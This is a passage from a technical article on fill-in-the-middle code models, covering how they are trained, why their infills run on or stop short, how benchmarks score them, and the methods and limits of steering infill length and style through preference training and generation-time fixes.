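# Steering fill-in-the-middle language models toward the length and style a user wants

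## How fill-in-the-middle models work and what they are not told

A fill-in-the-middle (FIM) model is a language model that writes the missing text between a given beginning and ending. Its main use is in code editors, where it suggests code to go between what is above and below the cursor. For example, suppose a Python function starts with `def area(w, h):` and ends with `return a`, and the cursor is on an empty line between them. An ordinary language model continues text from left to right, so it is given only the first line and may well write a whole function body with its own return statement. A FIM model is also given `return a`, which shows that the missing line must assign a value to `a`, as in `a = w * h`.

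The text before the gap is the prefix, the text after it is the suffix, and the text that belongs in the gap is the middle. Whatever a model writes there is an infill. An infill can be as small as a missing argument in a function call or as large as a function body, and *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) lists both as uses. Fill-in-the-middle is widespread. *From Completion to Editing* (2026) names StarCoder, DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen-Coder and Code Llama among the model families that learned it in training, and GitHub Copilot and Continue.dev among the tools that rely on it for Tab completion. The paper also argues that newer agent tools such as Claude Code and Cline need something more flexible.

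### Moving the middle to the end

A left-to-right model predicts each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it, so it has no way to use a suffix that comes later. Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, got round this at OpenAI by rearranging the training data and leaving the design of the model alone. Their procedure goes like this:

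1. Choose a share of the training documents at random, half of them in the main experiments, and leave the rest in their normal order.
2. Cut each chosen document at two random points. The cuts fall between characters, before the text becomes tokens, and each of the three pieces is on average a third of the document.
3. Move the middle piece to the end.
4. Put a special marker token in front of each piece, so that the model can tell prefix, suffix and middle apart.
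5. Put an end token after the middle.
6. Train on the result by ordinary next-token prediction, over all three pieces.

If the rearranged document consists of tokens $z_1, \dots, z_n$, training maximizes

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1}).$$

The terms for the middle come last in the sum, so they are conditioned on both the prefix and the suffix. They add up to $\log P(\text{middle} \mid \text{prefix}, \text{suffix})$, which is the quantity an editor needs. To get an infill, the editor's software gives the model the prefix and suffix with their markers, and the model generates the middle.

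Much of the trouble with infilling comes from the end token. This is the same token that separates documents in ordinary training, but after a middle it also means that the infill is complete and joins the suffix. The software keeps sampling until the model produces the end token or the infill reaches the token budget, the maximum number of tokens allowed for one infill. Within that budget, the length of the infill depends on when the model produces the end token, and nobody sets it in advance.

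*InCoder* (Fried, Aghajanyan and colleagues, 2022) had used a similar rearrangement a few months earlier, with its own token for the end of a gap and room for several gaps in one file. Bavarian and colleagues mainly added evidence about the drawbacks of training models to infill. They trained models of eight sizes, from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with and without the rearranged documents, on code and on natural language. The models trained to infill predicted ordinary left-to-right text just as well as the others. Adding the skill afterwards was much harder. Of 16 attempts to teach a finished left-to-right model to infill, only the most aggressive matched a model trained to infill from the start.

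Training on text cut between characters also matters, because people leave the cursor in the middle of words and delete stretches of code with imprecise boundaries. On a test with gaps at arbitrary positions, Bavarian and colleagues measured a pass rate of 32.1% for a model trained on cuts between characters, 10.2% for one trained on cuts between tokens, and 1.5% for one trained only on gaps of whole lines.

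There are two common ways to order the pieces. The table shows both for the `area` function, with the markers in words.

| Order | What the model reads | What it should write |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix-suffix-middle | prefix marker, `def area(w, h):`, suffix marker, `return a`, middle marker | `a = w * h`, end token |
| Suffix-prefix-middle | prefix marker, suffix marker, `return a`, middle marker, `def area(w, h):` | `a = w * h`, end token |

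In the second row, the prefix marker has no text directly after it, and the prefix follows the middle marker. Bavarian and colleagues chose this layout because a prefix-suffix-middle document has the same form when a random cut leaves the prefix empty, so training on one order carries over to the other. An alternative layout, with each marker directly before its own piece, works better when the prefix ends inside a word.

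Suffix-prefix-middle lets the software reuse the computation it has already done for the suffix, which usually stays the same as the programmer types and the prefix grows. It also scored slightly higher in the paper's tests, probably because the infill continues from the prefix with no marker in between. The paper's main models were trained on both orders in equal parts.

### What the input leaves out

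`a = w * h` is a good infill for the `area` function. So is a six-line version that checks that both numbers are positive, raises an error if they are not, and includes an explanatory comment. Both connect the prefix to the suffix and return the right area. The programmer may prefer one, but the model's input contains only a prefix, a suffix and some markers, with no field for length, style or purpose.

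The surrounding text provides some of this information. Bavarian and colleagues show infills that match the style of the passage around them, and a file full of terse code suggests that its owner likes terse code. A programmer can also describe what the missing code should do in a comment in the prefix, as in the infilling tasks in *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026). Length is harder to infer from the context, because two lines of code with a gap between them look the same whether the gap should hold one line or twenty.

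Commercial services work similarly. Mistral's *Fim*, the reference page for one such service, describes a request with a prompt, and Mistral's sample code adds a suffix. Optional settings limit the maximum and minimum number of tokens generated. A maximum of 50 cuts a long infill off at the fiftieth token, wherever in the code that falls, but does not make the model write a shorter infill that fits within the limit.

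Near the end of their paper, in a list of directions they "did not cover", Bavarian and colleagues attribute two failures, spurious content and infills that run out of tokens, to the model having no information about the length or style the user wants. They suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and instruction following, among other methods of controlling generation, could bring the models closer to what users intend. The proposal is two sentences long, and they did not test it. Runaway infills have remained a concern since the paper. Google Cloud's product page *Codestral 2*, for a Mistral infilling model it released in October 2025, advertises 50% fewer "runaway generations" than the previous version.

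The proposal conflates instructions with training on human preferences, which are different ideas. With an instruction, a user can specify what they want in a particular gap. Preference training alone doesn't let them do this, but it can change the model's default, for instance toward the shortest infill that joins the suffix. A default that suits most people will still be wrong for some.

### Instruction tuning, RLHF and preference optimization

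Instruction tuning is further training on pairs of instructions and good responses. It starts from a base model, which has only learned to predict text and tends to continue a request rather than carry it out. The standard account is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), one of the two papers that the 2022 proposal cites. They hired about 40 contractors to write example answers to prompts, then trained the language model GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with their answers. The model still learns to predict the next token, but from different data. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), models tuned this way also follow instructions that were not in the training set. This matters for infilling because nobody can write a demonstration for everything a programmer might want.

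RLHF starts from the observation that people find it easier to judge answers than to write them. In the version of Ouyang and colleagues, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learned from these rankings to give an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x, y)$, with higher scores for the answers people preferred. The language model $\pi$ then trained by reinforcement learning to maximize

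$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

The second term measures how far the model has moved from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Without this penalty, the model can drift toward strange outputs that the reward model scores too highly. The resulting models, InstructGPT, followed explicit limits such as "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less" more often than GPT-3 did, which is encouraging for length control. However, the contractors had to guess what the author of each prompt wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the contractors may have guessed wrong. A contractor who judges infills from the prefix and suffix alone would lack the same information that the model lacks.

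Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the RLHF objective above, whose best solution has a known form:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

Here $Z(x)$ is a normalizing constant that is too expensive to compute. Let $s(x, y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ stand for how much more likely training has made an answer, on a logarithmic scale. Solving for the reward then gives $r(x, y) = \beta \, s(x, y) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The usual statistical model of preferences depends only on the difference between two rewards, so when it compares a preferred answer $y_w$ with a rejected answer $y_l$, the constant cancels. What remains is a loss that needs nothing except the language model and a frozen copy of its starting point:

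$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \, [\, s(x, y_w) - s(x, y_l) \,]\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. For infilling, $x$ would be the prefix and suffix, $y_w$ an infill that stops at the right place, and $y_l$ one that carries on past it. Rafailov and colleagues themselves tested the method on the sentiment of generated text, on summaries and on dialogue, where it did at least as well as RLHF.

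### How researchers score infills

Most tests of infilling on code go back to HumanEval, which Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, released as a test of writing whole functions. It has 164 Python problems, each with a description, a reference solution and an average of 7.7 unit tests, which run the code and check its output. The usual score is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ generated answers passes all the tests. To estimate it for one problem, Chen and colleagues generate $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones and compute

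$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

For $k = 1$ this is $c/n$. Averaged over all problems, pass@1 is the expected share of problems that a model solves with its first answer. It is the natural metric for an editor that shows one suggestion at a time.

Fried and colleagues turned HumanEval into an infilling test by deleting lines from the reference solutions. Single-line infilling removes each non-blank line in turn, which gives 1,033 tasks. Multi-line infilling removes every possible run of consecutive lines, which gives 5,815. Bavarian and colleagues added random span infilling, with ten tasks per problem and 1,640 in total, in which the gap can begin and end anywhere, even inside a word. Using the suffix raised an InCoder model's pass rate on single-line tasks from 48.2% to 69.0%.

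None of the three tests measures whether an infill is what a user would have wanted. The dataset page on Hugging Face lists each task's fields as an identifier, the function name, the prompt, the suffix, the reference solution and the tests. An infill with a needless comment or an unused variable passes as long as the function returns the right values.

*Evaluation of LLMs on Syntax-Aware Code Fill-in-the-Middle Tasks* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces the other relevant benchmark, SAFIM (Syntax-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle). It is much larger, with 17,720 tasks in Python, Java, C++ and C#, and each gap covers a complete unit of code. The unit is a block of statements in 8,781 tasks, a condition that controls a loop or a branch in 8,629, and a call to an outside library in 310. Unit tests check the infills, except for library calls, where a program compares the infill with the original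 code. Each model gets one attempt per task, and the score is pass@1.

SAFIM scores need careful interpretation because Gong and colleagues trim the infills before testing them. For a missing block, their program deletes lines from the end of the infill until it is a single block that fits the structure of the original file. The program uses the type of the missing unit, which the model isn't given, so trimming partly makes up for the length information missing from the input. On the block tasks, trimming raised Code Llama 13B's score from 16.4% to 41.4%, because the model often wrote a correct block and then kept going. StarCoder's score rose only from 42.7% to 44.1%. Fried and colleagues gave their left-to-right baselines similar help by cutting each answer to the true number of missing lines, while InCoder's infilling mode had to stop without that help.

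## Why infills run on, stop short or wander off topic

SAFIM trims infills because models often write past the point where they should stop. Bavarian and colleagues describe this failure and several related ones in an appendix to their 2022 paper. Their examples are all in prose, where the problem is easy to see, but similar failures happen in code.

### What goes wrong

Sometimes the prefix and suffix are almost unrelated. In one example, a dentist tells a patient that all of the patient's teeth have to come out, and the infill must lead from there to "No one can predict the future." Models can write a very long infill to connect the two, and they usually hit the length limit before reaching the suffix. Bavarian and colleagues point out that people find such gaps hard too. Asking for a short infill might not help, because there may be no good short one.

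Easy gaps also cause problems. A passage that opens with "Dogs are friendly animals" goes on to koalas, monkeys, whales, owls, penguins and crocodiles, with one adjective for each. The sentences are fine, but there are too many of them. As it runs on, the model may write its own ending to the prefix, which makes the real suffix redundant.

A model that doesn't stop when it should may also start copying the suffix, and large models did this too. Language models are good at continuing patterns, so once a passage has appeared twice, a third copy becomes likely. The model can then get stuck in a loop. In the example, "The way is not in the sky" and "The way is in the heart" alternate until the model reaches its token limit. The text ends with "the the heart" because the infill is cut off where the real suffix begins.

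Generation stops when an infill reaches the token budget, even if the text doesn't yet connect to the suffix. Bavarian and colleagues show two infills for a passage that starts with a childhood love of video games and ends with how the narrator became interested in AI research. The good infill connects the two through the idea of building bots that play better than people. The bad one describes playing for 13 hours a day, then stops at "I would often skip classes and go to", and the suffix follows immediately. A larger budget might have let the infill reach the suffix properly, but there is no way to know in advance how large it must be.

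Cutting this infill back to its last complete line or paragraph doesn't fix it, though that often fixes an unfinished ending in ordinary left-to-right text. If you delete the unfinished sentence about skipping classes, the passage still never mentions AI, so the suffix still makes no sense.

*Planning-Aware Code Infilling via Horizon-Length Prediction* (Ding, Ding and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example in code. The infill has to set up speech recognition and end so that it connects to a call to `Recognizer()`. The model includes the recognizer, which the program needs, but puts it in too early. Cutting the infill off there would remove other statements the program needs, but keeping all of it gives invalid code.

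Trimming only works when the model has written a good infill and then kept writing. Some tests still depend on trimming. *Distilled Continuous Diffusion Language Models Can Write Code in Few Steps* (2026) fills a 64-token gap on the single-line HumanEval tasks and keeps only the first line, so the score doesn't reflect anything the model wrote after it.

### Why the end token gets too little probability

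The animal list has many acceptable lengths, and this alone makes the end token less likely. Suppose a gap could hold one to ten sentences, with every length equally plausible. After the first sentence, the end token has a probability of 1/10, because only one of the ten lengths stops there. The model will probably continue, even though stopping would be fine. If the infill reaches the end of the fifth sentence, six lengths are still possible and the probability is 1/6.

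For a simpler illustration, let the end token have a probability of 0.3 at every sentence boundary. The chance of passing $n$ boundaries without stopping is

$$(1 - 0.3)^n,$$

which for five boundaries is $0.7^5 \approx 0.17$. About 17% of infills will therefore be longer than five sentences. One sentence is the single most likely length, yet 70% of infills are longer than that.

Even a model that copied its training data perfectly would produce these lengths if 30% of the writers who reached each boundary stopped there. The real probability also changes from one boundary to the next. In a list, each new item makes another one more likely, so the chance of stopping may fall as the list grows. With a 0.1 chance of stopping at each boundary, 59% of infills would go past the fifth.

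The method of choosing tokens can make this worse. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so if another token has a probability of 0.35 at every boundary, it will never choose an end token at 0.3, and the 17% becomes 100%. Bavarian and colleagues used nucleus sampling, which draws from the smallest set of top tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold, in their case 0.95. The end token could therefore drop out of the set only when its probability was below 0.05.

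In *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) proved that for any decoding method that ignores some tokens at each step, there is a language model that always stops eventually under full sampling but never stops under that method. They also tested ordinary left-to-right models. With greedy decoding, the small language model GPT-2 failed to end 37.9% of its continuations of Wikipedia passages within 500 tokens. Nucleus sampling failed far less often in their tests on older recurrent networks, where at most 0.13% of continuations did not end. The finding is therefore most relevant to software that decodes greedily, as Ding and colleagues did in their infilling tests.

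Welleck and colleagues forced GPT-2 to stop by making the end token steadily more likely as the text grew. None of its continuations then ran past the limit, but its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts real text, rose from 20.9 to 27.3. The chance of stopping also rises whether or not the text has reached a good place to stop, which is what matters in an infill.

### What random cutting teaches a model about length

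A model learns how long infills tend to be from the middles in its training data. When two random cuts divide a document, the distribution of those lengths follows from simple geometry. Let the document have length 1, and let the cuts fall independently and uniformly at $u$ and $v$. Each pair of cuts is a point in a square with sides of length 1. The middle is longer than $x$ when $|u - v| > x$, and the points that satisfy this form two right triangles in opposite corners, each with two sides of length $1 - x$. Put together, the triangles make a square, so

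$$P(\text{middle} > x) = (1-x)^2.$$

On average, the middle takes up a third of the document. A quarter of middles take up more than half, and 81% take up more than a tenth.

These middles are long compared with what a programmer usually needs. The models of Bavarian and colleagues read 2,048 tokens at a time. When a document fills that window, the middle averages about 680 tokens, and only about 1% of middles have ten tokens or fewer. In the single-line HumanEval tasks, by contrast, the missing line averages about nine tokens (Liu, Yang and Su, 2026, *Diffusion LMs Can Approximate Optimal Infilling Lengths Implicitly*).

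Training on long middles may cause models to write long infills. In a preliminary experiment by Bavarian and colleagues, training on middles of exactly one word significantly improved accuracy on fill-in-the-blank tests. Work on other tasks also links the end token to training lengths. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025), a paper on image captioning, reviews a finding that models trained on longer captions often fail to stop, partly because the end token loses probability. It also describes the opposite problem in machine translation, where models give short outputs too much probability and stop early.

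But the context also gives a model evidence of how long the middle should be, because a missing line looks different from a missing half of a file. Even if only 1% of a large dataset has middles of a given length, that is still many examples to learn from. A proper test would train otherwise identical models on middles of different lengths and count how often each one runs on. Neither Bavarian and colleagues nor Ding and colleagues report such a test.

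The evidence about where the cuts fall is better. Bavarian and colleagues' comparison, cited earlier for its results on random spans, also covered gaps of whole lines. Its three models each had 411 million parameters and differed only in where the cuts fell.

| Cuts in training | Single-line gaps | Multi-line gaps | Random spans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between lines | 58.6% | 26.9% | 1.5% |
| Between tokens | 54.8% | 24.2% | 10.2% |
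| Between characters | 55.7% | 25.0% | 32.1% |

The line-trained model was slightly better at filling whole lines but failed almost completely on gaps that could start or end anywhere. In training, its middles had always stopped at the end of a line. The token-trained model had never been trained on a gap that split a token. Since all three models learned from randomly chosen spans, the lengths of their middles should have been similar. The experiment therefore shows that a model learns where to stop from where its training text was cut, but it reveals little about how much the model will write.

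Split tokens remain a problem for language models generally. *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) reports that models still write significantly worse continuations when a prompt ends partway through a token, which is common in languages that don't reliably separate words with spaces. *MHRC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for completing hardware code, however, avoids random spans because they can break the syntax and because developers expect complete lines or blocks. Bavarian and colleagues recommend always including some cuts between characters. This seems sensible even if most requests are for whole lines, since, judging by the table, it lowers single-line scores by about three percentage points but prevents near-total failure elsewhere.

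### Three possible causes

Bavarian and colleagues attribute these failures to missing information about what the user wants, but their examples suggest two other causes. The model may be unable to plan text that connects to the suffix, or it may reach the suffix and then fail to produce the end token.

| Cause | Typical sign | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning | The infill never reaches a point where the suffix fits | Training that improves planning |
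| Missed end token | A good infill with more text after it | Another sample, or trimming |
| Missing information | A valid infill of the wrong length or style | Telling the model what the user wants |

These problems can occur together. If the context doesn't show how long the infill should be, the model spreads its probability over many lengths and is more likely to miss the end token. Bavarian and colleagues found that numbered examples in the prompt made models much better at stopping, probably because the examples made the intended length clearer.

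**Poor planning.** Ding and colleagues argue that predicting one token at a time doesn't teach a model to plan for a distant suffix. To measure this, they counted infills that failed the tests and contained the correct last line, but had something else after it. These made up between 5.5% and 9.9% of infills from four models, averaged over SAFIM's two sets of block tasks. They interpret these infills as correct code in the wrong order, but a correct block followed by extra code that breaks it would also be counted, so the figures probably include missed end tokens too.

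Ding and colleagues also examined the models' hidden states, the internal numbers that a network computes at each token. They used linear regression to predict from these numbers what share of the middle was still to come. The regression explained 36% to 52% of the variation in models with ordinary training, and 91% to 93% in models also trained to predict the remaining share. The ordinary models' hidden states therefore held some information about how much was left, so the paper's conclusion that ordinary training doesn't give a model a sense of this is too strong. But the improvement suggests that the text contained useful clues about length that the ordinary models didn't make easily available.

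The measure is somewhat forgiving because the remaining share starts near 1 and ends at 0 for every infill, whatever its length. A model could get part of the way to a high score just by recognizing where an infill begins and ends.

Other research on planning has mixed results. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models that wrote text from an artificial grammar mainly planned the next few tokens. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes a model that had to write a function for forming the largest number from some digits. An internal feature was already promoting `sort` before the model wrote `digits` in `digits.sort()`. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model wrote a different solution. The same paper cites earlier work in which Claude 3.5 Haiku stored possible rhyme words well before it needed them. These results show that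 models can plan ahead, but not that they can plan a long infill that meets a fixed ending.

Trimming gives a rough idea of how often models miss the end token. If an infill fails the tests as written but passes after trimming, the model must have written working code and then broken it by continuing. Ding and colleagues compared SAFIM scores with and without trimming for two DeepSeek-Coder models and two StarCoder2 models. Average scores were 1.8 to 5.2 percentage points lower without trimming. This is a much smaller difference than in the original SAFIM paper, where trimming raised Code Llama 13B's score on the block tasks by 25 points. Even with trimming, the four models failed between 37% and 47% of tasks, for reasons that could include poor planning and ordinary programming errors.

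An infill may run on or stop short because the model lacks information about how long it should be. The most direct test would be to tell the model the intended length and see whether the infill improves. Liu and colleagues did something close to this with diffusion language models, which fill a block of masked positions over several steps instead of from left to right. Standard versions need someone to set the number of positions beforehand. In one example, the correct infill has ten tokens. With four positions, the model's code is incomplete, and with 16 it adds unnecessary code that can divide by zero.

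On single-line tasks, three diffusion models passed between 22% and 63% of the tests when every gap had the same preset length of 4, 8, 16 or 32 tokens. With the true length for each gap, they passed 87% to 88%. This improvement probably overstates the benefit for left-to-right models, because they can stop at any point, while a diffusion model given the wrong number of positions has to leave something out or add padding. The exact token count is also a clue to the answer, and no user would provide one.

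### What training can and cannot recover

Suppose that 60% of programmers with the same prefix and suffix want one line of code, and 40% want a longer version that checks its inputs. A model that writes the two versions in these proportions will give a programmer the version they want in $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of cases. Training can raise this to 60% by making the model always write the short version.

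It cannot go any higher with a single suggestion. Both groups send the model the same input, so the model has no way to treat them differently. More generally, let $x$ be the prefix and suffix and $z$ what the user wants. If the possible wishes are incompatible, the largest share of users that one infill can satisfy is

$$\max_z P(z \mid x).$$

This limit applies to every form of training, including RLHF and DPO, as long as the model is given only the prefix and suffix. Better training can bring a model closer to the limit, but raising it requires more information about the user.

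There is good evidence that training can improve the default. In *From Output to Evaluation*, Ahmad, Majumdar and Ginsburg (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder models on about a million infilling examples. The prompts asked for a middle that fitted the surrounding code and did not overlap the suffix, but gave no length. On single-line gaps, the pass rate of the 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model rose from 47.1% to 91.6%. Much of this gain must come from learning the task in general, so the effect of trimming infills to one line is more informative about stopping. Trimming raised the score to 53.3% before fine-tuning but lowered it to 88.7% afterwards, so the model had become better at stopping than the one-line rule.

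The fine-tuned model still had trouble on random spans, where trimming its output raised its score from 34.2% to 43.0%. This trimming removes text that repeats the end of the prefix or the beginning of the suffix, so it has little to do with a user's taste. More training on random spans might fix this problem.

One of the fine-tuned model's infills shows the remaining problem. The original function counts even and odd digits, and the missing part is a single line that loops over the digits of `abs(num)`. The model instead wrote five lines that remove the minus sign from negative numbers and then start the loop. The code works, but the prefix and suffix don't indicate which style the user wants. A programmer who wanted compact code would be annoyed by the five lines, while one who preferred explicit steps might like them better than the original.

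One objection is that, in most cases, nearly everyone with the same prefix and suffix wants the same thing, so the limit is close to 100% and hardly matters. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Predict, Don't Iterate*. They put one masked position in the gap, ran a diffusion model once, and trained a small network to predict the length of the missing text from the model's hidden states. On single-line tasks, the prediction was within one token of the true length 45% of the time and within five tokens 86% of the time.

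So the context contains a lot of information about length, at least in short Python functions. But five tokens is a generous margin when the average answer has fewer than ten. The "true" length is also that of an existing solution, so the five-line infill above would count as an error. Xu, Liu, Ahmad and their respective colleagues don't measure what a programmer would have wanted, so how often people want different infills in the same context remains unknown. That frequency determines how much the limit matters in practice.

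The context is probably less informative about the right length in prose than in code. Liu and colleagues used their diffusion models' confidence to search for that length, and this helped less with stories, abstracts and reviews than with code. They attribute the difference to the many valid lengths a gap in ordinary text can have.

Preference training may also fall short of the limit. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study human judgments that depend on information the reward model isn't given, which they call hidden context. A programmer's unstated wish is one example. They prove that, with unlimited data and randomly chosen comparisons, the standard method ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others.

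To see what this could mean for infilling, suppose there are three versions of the same code: a short one, one with an input check, and one with the check and a long comment. 55% of people prefer them in that order, and the other 45% like the version with only the check best and the short one least. The table shows how often each version wins.

| Version | Against short | Against check | Against check and comment | Average |
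|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Check | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| Check and comment | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

The version with only the check gets the highest score, although it is the first choice of 45% of people and the short version is the first choice of 55%. A model that maximizes this score would give everyone the version with only the check. This might be a reasonable compromise between users, since nobody gets their least favorite, but it doesn't identify what any one of them wants. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that the same averaging can smooth away rare but important preferences.

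Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range can show that people disagree about an infill, but not which side the current user is on.

More information about what the user wants can get around this limit. It might come from the user's other files, logs of how they edited earlier suggestions, or a direct request. Offering several different suggestions would also work, because the user could then choose. *Evaluating and Achieving Controllable Code Completion in Code LLM* (2026) tests direct requests with 909 Python tasks that specify how much code to write or what kind of block it should be.

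## Fixes at generation time: hints, repeated sampling and trimming

The software around the model can reduce some of these failures without retraining it. It can add hints to the text, sample several infills and pick one, or trim an infill before inserting it. Bavarian and colleagues recommend hints and repeated sampling in the appendix to their 2022 paper, while benchmarks mostly use trimming.

### Numbered hints

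Numbering the items in a list shows the model how much text is missing. OpenAI's guide to inserting text, written for an endpoint last updated in July 2023, includes a recipe for hot chocolate in which the prefix ends with "1." and the suffix continues with steps 2, 3 and 4. The model writes "Boil water" and stops, because the suffix already contains step 2. Without the numbers, two or three steps would fit as well as one.

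Bavarian and colleagues apply the same idea to passages that had gone wrong. The animals become a numbered list of three items. The lines about the way and the heart, which had repeated in a loop, become the first item under the heading "Section 1", followed by a second item and the heading "Section 2".

They advise putting numbered items on both sides of the gap. Unnumbered examples in the prefix alone often make the problem worse. Suppose the prefix contains three short sayings and the suffix opens with a fourth. The model could connect to the fourth saying, or it could treat the suffix as a separate example and keep adding sayings before it. Extra examples don't show which is right, and they strengthen the pattern of one saying after another.

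In a numbered list, a second "2." would break the count, but the model can still leave a blank line and start a new list at 1, as many documents do. Bavarian and colleagues warn that this happens by accident. They show examples of the method but no success rates, so it is unclear how often it fails.

The method also suits only some texts. Programmers don't number the lines around a gap, and adding numbers requires a count of the missing items, which the software usually doesn't have.

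When the target length is known, a model can stick to it closely by counting in its output. Xie and Lee (2025), in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, told chat models to write a numbered marker before each word, counting down from the target length, and deleted the markers afterwards. For passages of 1 to 1,000 words, GPT-4.1 hit the exact length 94.2% of the time, compared with 1.9% when the prompt only stated the length. In code, the markers could count complete lines instead of words. *Plan-and-Write* (2025) describes a related method in which the model counts words as it writes, then makes the text fluent in a second step.

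Counting with markers lowered GPT-4.1's quality score by almost a full point on a set of instructions with length limits, though writing a free draft first recovered much of the loss. The smaller o4-mini sometimes refused the task or stopped after a few markers. Generating a marker for every word at least doubles the number of tokens. Xie and Lee didn't test the method on gaps followed by a suffix.

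### Drawing several infills

Bavarian and colleagues also recommend EOT-aware best-of-n sampling, which means generating several infills for the same gap and preferring those that produce the end token (EOT). If more than one does, the software can rank them by likelihood or another measure.

Let $q$ be the share of infills for a gap that fail to end within the token budget. If the samples are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ ends is

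$$1 - q^n.$$

With $q = 0.5$ and $n = 4$, this is about 94%. OpenAI's guide recommends three to five samples and a budget of more than 256 tokens. It also suggests a higher temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, so that the samples differ. With greedy decoding, they would all be identical.

The formula applies to a single gap, and using an average $q$ makes the method look better than it is. Suppose half of all gaps always end and the other half, like the dentist passage, never do. The average $q$ is 0.5, but four samples still succeed on only half of the gaps. In general, the average of $q^n$ over many gaps is at least as large as the average $q$ raised to the power $n$, so the true success rate is at most what the formula gives.

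An infill that ends may still have the wrong length. In the animal passage, the model could produce the end token after one animal or after six, and this method would accept either. According to OpenAI's guide, the status "stop" is a sign that the infill has connected to the suffix. But the service also returns "stop" when the model generates a stop sequence the user chose. If that sequence is a line break, the status shows only that the model finished a line.

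Selection can also favor short infills. In the earlier example, where the end token had a probability of 0.3 at every sentence boundary, 30% of infills were one sentence long. If an editor generates four infills at once, all at the same speed, and shows whichever finishes first, the share of displayed infills that are one sentence long rises to $1 - 0.7^4 \approx 76\%$.

Waiting for all four and ranking them by likelihood also tends to favor short infills. The likelihood of an infill is the product of its token probabilities, so every extra token lowers it. If each token has a probability of 0.8, an infill of five tokens scores 0.33 and one of 20 tokens scores 0.01. Averaging the log probability per token removes this penalty, but a long, repetitive infill can then score well because its tokens are predictable.

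A bias toward short infills may help, since spurious infills are usually too long, but it is a drawback for a programmer who wants the longer version with input checks.

### What trimming rules assume

The trimming rules in the table come from Ding et al., Ahmad et al. and Gong et al. In the RepoEval, CrossCodeEval and CrossCodeLongEval benchmarks, the model also gets relevant code from other files in the project.

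| Benchmark and gap | What the rule keeps | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, single line | The first line that isn't blank or a comment | The answer is one line |
| HumanEval, multi-line | As many such lines as the original answer has | The number of lines is available |
| HumanEval, random span | Everything except text that repeats the end of the prefix or the start of the suffix | Any such repetition is a mistake |
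| RepoEval and CrossCodeLongEval | As many lines as the original answer has | The number of lines is available |
| CrossCodeEval | The first complete statement | The answer is one statement |
| SAFIM, block | The longest opening part that forms a single block | The answer is a block |
| SAFIM, condition or library call | The shortest opening part that forms a complete expression | The answer is an expression |

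A code editor has no original answer, so it can't use that answer's line count to trim an infill. It can always remove overlaps between the infill and the surrounding code, but even this can damage correct code. The function that Ahmad and colleagues published deletes overlaps as short as one character. Suppose the prefix is `print(len(`, the infill is `x)` and the suffix is `)`. Together they make `print(len(x))`, which is valid, but the function deletes the infill's bracket because the suffix begins with the same character.

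Deliberate overlaps can also help models infill. In *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) wanted suggestions from chat models, many of which had not been trained to infill. They told the models to begin by repeating part of the prefix and end by repeating part of the suffix, then removed the repeated text. On HumanEval's random spans, this raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate from 56.1% to 73.0% and Llama 3.1 70B's from 7.4% to 49%. Most of the earlier errors were formatting problems or duplicated code, which this method is well suited to fix.

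A parser, a program that checks whether code is grammatical, can find a stopping point without access to the correct completion. Melcer, Fulton and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Constrained Decoding for Fill-in-the-Middle Code Language Models*, using the model SantaCoder on 95,390 gaps in real Python files. Without any intervention, the model produced a file that parsed in 68.5% of cases. Cutting the same output at a point where the whole file parsed raised this to 94.6%. A stricter method, which also blocked tokens that could never lead to a valid file, reached 95.0%, so almost all of the gain came from finding a place to stop. However, the test covers only grammar, and code that parses may still do nothing useful.

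Prose has no comparable check. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) found that open models filling gaps in stories often added phrases like "Here is the answer", repeated the prompt or explained their choices. The researchers marked the real infill in 400 outputs by hand and wrote extraction rules from the patterns they found. Such rules can remove an introduction or an explanation, but they can't remove an extra paragraph of story because it looks just like the rest of the infill.

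### Does a trained model still need trimming?

If a model has learned where to stop, trimming should no longer help. Ahmad and colleagues tested this on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

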